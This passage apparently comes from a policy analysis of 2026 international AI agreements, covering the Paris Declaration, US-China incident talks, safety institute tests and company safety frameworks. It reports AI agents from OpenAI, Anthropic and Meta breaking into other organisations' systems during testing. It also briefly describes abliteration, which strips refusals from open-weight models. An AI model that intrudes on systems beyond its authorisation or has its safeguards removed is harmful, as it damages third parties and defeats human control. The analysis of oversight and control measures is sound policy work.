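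Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then praised China's leadership in founding WAICO. Neither the United States nor China seems to have demanded exclusive loyalty, and Kazakhstan, which has minerals to sell, has good reason to accept both offers. BRICS is not simply a Chinese bloc, since its members India and the United Arab Emirates both signed the American declaration in San Francisco, and India did so while it chaired BRICS.

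Canada, Mexico, Nigeria and Switzerland appear to have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. The comparison is incomplete because the accounts cited above list only 20 of Pax Silica's signatories and 37 of WAICO's.

The memberships of Pax Silica and WAICO support part of the club explanation. Governments did join for access, and at least one accepted it from both sides. The memberships offer less evidence that a safety duty would have driven members away. Many Pax Silica members have accepted stronger safety language elsewhere, and there is no public evidence that any WAICO member objected to such language.

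The mandate explanation also fits Pax Silica quite well. Its organisers work on economic affairs at the State Department, and a supply-chain coalition will naturally write about supply chains. The explanation fits WAICO less well, because WAICO's purpose is the governance of AI as a whole. Two plausible reasons for its vague wording are the sponsor's reluctance to bind its own companies and the difficulty of negotiating with 28 other states.

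China has also offered something closer to a safety service, though outside WAICO. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If WAICO took this up, it could attract members by offering help with safety.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

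Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

These talks are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that rivalry pushes safety out, because the sponsors had no members to attract and each was exposed to the other's mistakes. A Chinese system that accidentally attacked an American hospital, for example, could start a crisis.

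The incentives also differ because both countries build frontier models. Suppose that a precaution costs each country $300 million, and that each country's precaution prevents $1 billion in losses worldwide, including $200 million in the United States and $200 million in China. A country that acts alone pays $300 million to save itself $200 million, so it loses $100 million. If both act, each saves $400 million and gains $100 million after paying for its own precaution. But a country gains more, $200 million, if the other acts and it does not.

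On these invented figures, both governments have reason to make a deal and to cheat on it. They would want to check each other's compliance, which is hard when each regards its models as a strategic advantage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he still saw the talks as a way to build confidence.

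The agreement on the channel leaves out almost everything officials would need to use it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not define the incidents or the information each side would share. The arrangement is at level 1 because it names a procedure but no specific hazard. It will reach level 3 once the two governments agree that it covers a specific hazard, such as cyberattacks by AI agents.

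Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules at home obliging big AI developers to tell it about serious incidents. The two sides would then have to settle how grave an incident must be before one informs the other, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

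Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. This distinction affects who should answer the phone, because a laboratory accident needs engineers who can explain what the system is doing, while word of a suspected attack on nuclear command systems would have to reach both presidents quickly.

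### What followed in November

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech reported on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. Testing before release is a much more specific subject than "risks and benefits", but neither government had promised such an exchange in the September announcement. Bessent also said, in Sputnik's paraphrase, that the two sides were still "establishing" the incident channel.

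Four days later, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration. American officials were preparing to discuss testing methods with China while organising a coalition to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors. The two policies are compatible if the talks stay general, but they conflict when a test reveals what a model can do or when a useful warning about an accident must disclose the weakness that caused it. Triolo expected the incident channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

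## How safety risks do get into agreements

Britain and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on dangerous misuse and loss of control six days before they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Paris text is at safety level 3, and the San Francisco text is at level 0.

The Paris text needed consent only from those who chose to sign it. Governments have also left safety work to technical institutes, which can compare tests without negotiating a declaration, and have written a treaty with exceptions broad enough for reluctant states to accept it.

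### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, in person and by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, and all eight signed with France. The Dutch government's website, Government.nl, also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

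Stanciuc gives a different list, with six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on the governments, because the Netherlands is a signatory.

The declaration has three parts, on evaluation, accountability and incident reporting. The table separates firm promises from points the signatories left open.

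| Subject | Who | Firm promise | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings | Which tests to use, who runs the shared repository, what counts as sensitive |
| Accountability | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build ways to shut models down | How much access outside evaluators get |
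| Accountability | Governments | None specific to them | Laws on who answers for large-scale damage |
| Incident reporting | Governments, researchers and developers | Share information and build early warning systems | Whether to create a new mechanism for cooperation |
| Incident reporting | Governments | Offer whistleblowers safe, confidential channels | When these channels will open |

The signatories want the common tests to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Neither loss of control nor nuclear risks appeared in the G7 ministers' declaration six months earlier.

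The developers' most concrete promise is to install "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop the models they control, including models still in training or used only inside the company. This promise alone would put the declaration at level 3, because it addresses loss of control and is not qualified by "as appropriate".

A shutdown mechanism cannot stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Users can also alter such a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, a technique known as abliteration. The developers only "acknowledge" this risk and defend the benefits of open models in the same sentence. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so all three had an interest in mild wording.

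Some promises sound firmer in the French presidency's account of the meeting, as ABC Color relays it, than in the declaration. The account says developers committed to making evaluation by independent experts easier. The declaration adds "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already chooses its own testers could continue to do so. The account also says policymakers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, but in the declaration they only "recognize the need" for laws that do this.

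All the signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could be demanding in a country with detailed standards, but it requires very little of a company in a country that has none.

The part on incidents depends on national systems that many countries lack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments without such arrangements can still agree on how to classify incidents, but they will have few reports to exchange.

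### What the Paris signatories gave up

The signatories wrote that "tangible and immediate results" were urgent, but they set no deadline, next meeting or penalty. Libnanews (2026) also noted that the French presidency's communiqué had no timetable or sanctions. Even without guaranteeing action, a date would have let outsiders see a failure, as they did when France dropped the task from Seoul.

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety research group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. She also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Two companies could find the same dangerous ability, publish their results in the same format and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments.

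The signatories set no common limit, and a remark by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, may explain why. She supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews. A common limit would have required nine governments and nine competing companies to agree on which models nobody should release. The signatories instead left that decision to national authorities and the companies.

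The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so Macron obtained promises from American companies without their government's signature. A coalition that admits companies has this advantage, but only for promises a company can keep on its own. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco gains no new legal protection as a whistleblower, because that promise comes from governments and the US government did not make it.

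Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, which includes both missing powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said after the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reported, and he offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had announced the G20 plan at the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

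The G20 adopts declarations by consensus, so Britain would face the problem that Macron avoided. At the same Council meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. A G20 clause on exchanging test methods looks possible, but a duty to submit models for testing is much less likely.

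### The network of AI safety institutes

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and with international work on joint tests. The ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

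In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the American institute, like the British one, had dropped "Safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes the members' work without mentioning safety, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member. The network's founding statement gives specialised bodies the task of studying and testing for AI risks, so it is at level 3.

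The members carried out three joint tests in the network's first year.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Whether different institutes could run the same test and compare results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts | Whether safeguards against crime, privacy breaches and other harms hold outside English |
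| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | How to test systems that take many steps and use tools |

In the second exercise, the strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The institutes used a language model to judge the answers, and people reviewed its judgments. The model's reliability as a judge also varied by language, and some translations missed the cultural context that made a request dangerous. These differences matter for a country such as Kenya, whose institutions might otherwise rely on an English test to approve a system for Swahili speakers.

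The third exercise was mainly about method, and the institutes did not set out to rank models. One problem they faced is how many attempts an agent should get. Suppose an agent carries out a cyberattack in 10 per cent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts any success, will report

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

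or 65 per cent for the same agent, if the attempts are independent. Engineers can settle this by always reporting both figures, and they do not need a minister's approval to do it.

Technical staff can settle other questions in the same way, such as how to translate a prompt, when a person must check an automated judge, and how to keep developers from training their models on a test. They cannot decide whether a 65 per cent success rate should stop a release, and they cannot require a company to hand over a model. Those decisions need a law, a contract or the company's consent.

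The exercises also show the network's limits in 2025. None of them was mainly about biological weapons or loss of control, the two hazards that worry governments most in the stronger declarations. The United States, which founded the network, is not on the published participant lists for the second and third exercises.

Later political texts can draw on this work. The Paris signatories recognised the network's role in making evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They could refer to an existing network instead of negotiating a new one, which also suited governments that did not want another international organisation.

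Chinese specialists want similar work. The 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues appeared under the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with co-leads from China and the University of Cambridge. Its contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. Like the Paris signatories, they put coordinated safety evaluations first among their recommendations, and they want the results to be "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Their agreement suggests that a shared test method would be easier for Washington and Beijing to discuss than a shared limit, although the contributors did not speak for their governments.

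### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

Article 16 contains the convention's main duty on risk. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for how severe and how likely the harm is, and continue throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they include testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

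These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. Negotiators needed this choice to keep the participation of governments, above all the United States, that did not want an international treaty to regulate their private sector.

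The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though other international law still applies to those activities. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government could read that last exception in two ways after the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested before release, so the exception seems to exclude them from the convention. But an intrusion into another organisation's systems can expose private data, which would bring the test under the convention. The Paris developers' promise on shutdown is clearer because it explicitly covers training and internal use.

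The convention is at level 2 because the drafters express concern in the preamble about a specific misuse that causes serious harm: governments using AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. It doesn't reach level 3 because its duty to manage risk applies to any effect on rights and isn't directed at surveillance, weapons or loss of control. A generous coder could still award level 3, since that duty covers surveillance too.

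The only treaty here scores lower than the non-binding Paris text because it is about rights in ordinary uses of AI, such as a benefits office that refuses a claim. Its duty to assess risk still helps safety, because an official who must examine how a hospital's AI system affects the right to life will also look for dangerous malfunctions.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but no ratifications. Even if enough signatories have ratified it since, it does not require risk assessments from states that have only signed it.

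A narrower treaty might attract more governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that states begin with agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Such a ban would be easy to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits these weapons, however they are made. For the same reason, it would add little unless it also required developers to test whether their models can help make them, which would revive the dispute over access to models.

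### The incidents and warnings of summer 2026

The Paris Declaration followed several months of alarming news. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, several technology executives called for slower development.

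On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and lists its 22 endorsers, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission. The call is a joint appeal by individual leaders. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, but the UN did not adopt it.

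Governments in both the Chinese and American camps supported stronger language on control. The list includes leaders from Kazakhstan and South Africa, which had joined China's WAICO, and from Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the American Pax Silica.

The leaders want mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. These demands are firmer than the Paris clause on outside evaluation, probably because no company had to sign the Call. The leaders named a hazard by describing real break-ins by AI systems, but they addressed their demands to companies and governments in general and gave themselves no specific task. The Call is at level 2. Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions".

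Two days later, the French foreign minister chaired a Security Council discussion of AI. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks of global concern. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

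After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's Clément Delangue asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, but dpa-AFX also quotes him warning against "fear-based narratives". He considered the unequal distribution of powerful AI the biggest risk and defended open-source models as a remedy.

The Council heard speeches and seems to have adopted no text, so the meeting has no safety level. The Council had also met on AI in 2023 and 2024. The Times of Israel reported that President Trump told the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

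### Whether the events caused the agreements

The incidents had at least some influence on the Call, because the leaders cite them in its third paragraph. The Lithuanian press report *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*, from Diena.lt, goes further and says that the incidents and apocalyptic warnings prompted regulators and others to call for action. This is a journalist's explanation, without evidence from the people who drafted the Call.

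Støre gave the newspaper VG a slightly different reason, saying the initiative responded to concerns among AI company representatives about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The companies may have been reacting to the incidents, to what they knew about unreleased models, or both. Scientists gave their own warning in the UN panel's brief on loss of human control, which came out alongside the Call, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

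In the table, texts written after July 2026 are no stronger on safety than those written shortly before, which suggests that the incidents alone were not enough to strengthen agreements on safety.

| Text | Date in 2026 | Safety level | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers | May | 3 | Not mentioned |
| G7 leaders, growth statement | June | 2 | Not mentioned |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration | 12 September | 2 | Not mentioned |
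| Call for Control | 21 September | 2 | Implied by its demand for human control |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | 3 | Named |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November | 0 | Not mentioned |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | 19 November | 1 | Not mentioned |

Governments in BRICS and APEC knew about the same incidents as those in Paris, but their texts remained vague or dealt with hazards that existing ministries already handled. The incidents were therefore not enough to overcome the consensus rule or a host's other priorities.

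The work that led to the Paris meeting had also begun before July. ABC Color describes it as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. The G7 ministers had already named weapons and cyberattacks in May. The incidents therefore cannot explain why frontier hazards first returned to international texts in 2026.

France did not endorse the Call in September, though Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature did not mean opposition to the principle. Seven weeks later Macron hosted a declaration that cites the Call as part of its groundwork. He may have become more worried, or he may have preferred to lead his own initiative with Mistral taking part.

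The events more plausibly changed which hazards the willing governments named. In May the G7 ministers wrote about misuse and faulty design. By November the Paris signatories were writing about loss of control, "AI control incidents" and ways to shut down models before release. The July break-in involved unreleased models that OpenAI was still testing. Drafts of the Paris text from before July, if any exist, would show whether the shutdown clause predates the break-in.

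## Whether safety clauses change what governments and companies do

Omitting a safety clause matters only if including it would have changed what someone did. The best evidence comes from companies, because sixteen of them promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a specific document by a set date. Governments have rarely made AI safety promises that outsiders can check so easily.

### The promise made in Seoul

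Britain and South Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each participating company agreed to publish a safety framework, its own policy for managing severe risks from its models, before the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, divide these frameworks into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, which includes deciding who in the company is responsible.

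Tech Monitor reported that the companies also promised to end work on any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. This is the most demanding part of the text, but each company sets the limit that would trigger it. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise and said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

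### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

About 11 companies seem to have met the deadline. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and lists Nvidia among the companies that had not yet published one. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia to the companies with published frameworks.

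| Status in December 2025 | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published only a related document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Published neither | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly met every part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. No company earned more than a B−, and six got an F.

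Companies that published no safety framework faced no obvious penalty. Mistral missed a deadline that fell at a summit in its home country's capital, and it still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A few months later it signed the Paris Declaration. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, had not published a framework either.

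### How reviewers scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

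Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing clause on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores.

The frameworks were especially weak on points that would help an outsider predict a company's decisions. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

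The ranking has limits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They graded only the text of each framework. Meta scored 21 per cent on this measure and Google DeepMind 20, while a rating by AI Lab Watch that covered wider conduct gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

A company can also publish a framework and not follow it. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

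The Future of Life Institute looked at conduct as well as texts. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and the panel members chose their own weights for the indicators.

The Future of Life Institute's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might continue. It traces Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of the company's policy. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026 and lists nine versions in all. Frequent revision can be sensible when models change quickly, but it also lets a company drop its pledge to pause while still keeping its promise to have a framework.

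Outside review could make such changes easier to judge. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades commitments as written has to interpret the vague ones. If the company first turns those into specific controls, such as a required test before each release, the reviewer can check whether staff carried them out.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

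Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. They answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, when the OECD reviewed the answers, but most did not build frontier models.

Of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed reports, which the Future of Life Institute classes as substantive. Meta, xAI and Mistral are also based in G7 countries but filed nothing. The three Chinese developers filed nothing either. The institute does not grade the individual reports, and companies describe themselves in the questionnaire, so a report is better evidence of openness than of safe practice.

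The G7 revised the reporting framework in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, too soon to show whether the revision would attract more companies. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders left the reporting process out of their texts at Evian and so missed a chance to press for reports from Meta and Mistral, whose executives France had invited.

### Whether governments keep their promises

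Governments have kept some of their own promises on safety. In October 2023 the G7 promised to develop ways to monitor the Hiroshima code, and the reporting framework, a questionnaire, opened about 15 months later. Leaders in Seoul backed cooperation among AI safety institutes, and the institutes' network started work in November 2024. But ministers did not produce the risk thresholds for models that they had hoped to have ready for the Paris summit. Three cases are too few to establish that governments deliver reporting and expert cooperation more readily than limits on models.

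The G7 Research Group scores compliance with a selection of the leaders' commitments each year, and a sister group does the same for the G20. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average these scores and convert the result to a percentage:

compliance = 50 × (average score + 1)

Suppose the seven G7 members and the European Union promise to test frontier models. Four comply fully (scored +1), three partly (0) and one not at all (−1). The average score is 0.375, which converts to 69 per cent on a scale where −1 is 0 per cent and +1 is 100 per cent.

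Under this rule, a summit can raise its compliance score by drafting weaker clauses. If eight governments each announced a testing programme and then tested nothing, they might all get 0 for partial compliance, which converts to 50 per cent. If they had only promised to encourage an exchange of good practice, each could comply fully by holding a workshop, and the score would be 100 per cent.

An average across all AI commitments would be even harder to interpret, because most of them concern skills and adoption. The scorers also count relevant actions taken after a summit without having to show that the summit prompted them.

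### Delivery on capacity building

Promises of capacity building should be easier to check, since anyone can count money, trainees and processors, but the best-known figures are mostly targets or offers.

| Resource | Promise | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, announced in Kigali in April 2025 | A target for public, private and philanthropic money |
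| Money | Current AI, a partnership for public interest AI launched in Paris in February 2025 | $400 million in initial commitments towards a goal of $2.5 billion |
| People | 5,000 training places for developing countries, offered by China in July 2026 | Places offered, which may differ from the number of people trained |
| Computing power | Access to high-performance computing, in the UN resolution of August 2025 | A theme for discussion, with no quantity, supplier or date |

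None of these figures measures whether a fund has paid for projects or whether graduates of a training course can do something new. The table also shows that sponsors have put numbers on money and training, but the UN text does not specify any amount of computing power. Developing countries asking for processors would have a stronger claim if the text promised a certain number of processor hours a year.

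Even good delivery figures would be of little use for judging safety unless they included a separate count of regulators who learn to test models. The Seoul promise has left a clearer public record than these offers because it required a specific document by a specific date. A training clause could be just as clear if it specified how many regulators would learn to run a particular safety test, and by when.

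### Whether the clause caused the conduct

Some companies published safety frameworks before they promised to do so in Seoul. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. The Seoul text cannot have caused the first two frameworks, though it may have affected later versions.

The timing of other frameworks suggests a real effect. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Without the deadline, six companies on two continents would probably not have chosen the same few days.

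A fairer estimate compares the change among signatories with the change among companies that did not sign:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, seven signed the Seoul text. Three of the seven had a framework before the summit and five had one by June 2026, an increase of 29 percentage points. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and had no framework at either date, so a rough estimate of the effect of signing is also 29 points. If Google DeepMind wrote its framework because of the summit, the estimate rises to 43 points.

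Neither number deserves much confidence. The comparison group is only two companies, both Chinese. Z.ai, the only Chinese company among the seven signatories, also did not publish a framework, so the difference may reflect country more than signing. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework had the least reason not to.

Earlier voluntary commitments to the White House raise the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, which had signed in three rounds, and found that their scores were related to when they signed. The six highest scorers had all signed in the first round, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments. The scores therefore cannot show whether these companies did well because they signed early,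 received the association's advice or were already interested in safety.

Domestic law is another possible cause, especially of later changes. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's procedure for reporting serious incidents follows Californian and EU law. Mistral did not publish the Seoul framework or file a Hiroshima report, but it did sign the EU code.

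Law explains the rush of February 2025 less well, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Companies did already know that the EU duties were coming, however. The Seoul promise may also have influenced the laws. Legislators could require companies to publish and follow a kind of document that many of them had already written, which would have been harder without agreement on what a safety framework was.

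To isolate the effect of a clause, a researcher would need to compare similar companies under the same law, where some are bound by the clause and others are not for reasons unrelated to their plans. A host could arrange this by introducing a reporting promise to companies in stages and choosing the order by lot. The companies still waiting would be the comparison group. Dated internal drafts would also help, because they could show whether a company started work before or after it signed.

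The G7 ministers' declaration of May 2026 may offer a way to test whether safety clauses change what governments do, because it names some hazards, such as cyberattacks, and omits others, such as loss of control. If the clause matters, joint work on the named hazards should grow faster than joint work on the omitted ones, after allowing for earlier trends. The Paris Declaration covered the omitted hazards six months later, so the comparison is limited to those six months.

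### Safety clauses everywhere or a few specialised forums

The case for putting safety into every AI agreement is that different agreements include different governments. The Hiroshima process is centred on the G7, so it puts little pressure on Chinese developers. BRICS and WAICO include China, and the African Union includes dozens of governments that have no safety institute. Natorski notes that, despite hundreds of guides and principles, only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI talks. If safety appears only in specialised forums, officials outside them may encounter AI diplomacy mainly as training and investment.

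One objection to repeating a duty across agreements is that repetition can weaken it. Governments can sign a stock phrase such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" again without doing anything new. More agreements also make it easier for governments to choose the weakest, a practice known as forum shopping. For example, any government that endorsed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations can cite New Delhi, the weaker one, as the more recent consensus.

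New institutions could add to the number of forums available. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that covered 47 proposals for international AI institutions, including bodies to build scientific consensus, set norms, enforce restrictions and share benefits. These jobs differ enough that a single organisation might do several of them badly, so supporters of specialised forums may want more than one.

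Proposals for safety treaties give a practical reason for specialisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so the threshold has to change. One proposal would have governments review it every year, and two other researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. APEC's leaders had trouble agreeing on the term "AI", so they would be unlikely to keep such a threshold up to date.

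Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They argue that competition could otherwise lead states to neglect safety. The treaty would also cover information security and company governance, so an institute would not have to rely on model tests alone.

A specialised body has its own problems. Even when there are few alternatives, states can stay out of a strict forum, just as China and the United States did not sign the Paris Declaration. The science is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute has said current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A network with the power to pause development would therefore have to make high-stakes decisions on disputed evidence.

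In their 2020 paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a well-designed central regime could help, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. Their warning is a reason to begin with a narrow task, such as agreeing on how to test whether AI models can help people develop biological weapons, and to give the forum more power only if it does that well.

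General agreements could support specialised forums without copying their work. A bloc could fund places for its regulators on courses run by safety institutes, or ask its members to use the institutes' incident forms. This would also help with the coordinated verification that Zeng and colleagues propose, in which countries check and compare over time whether developers have kept their safety commitments. More governments could take part in the checking, which ministries could do even in a bloc without frontier developers.

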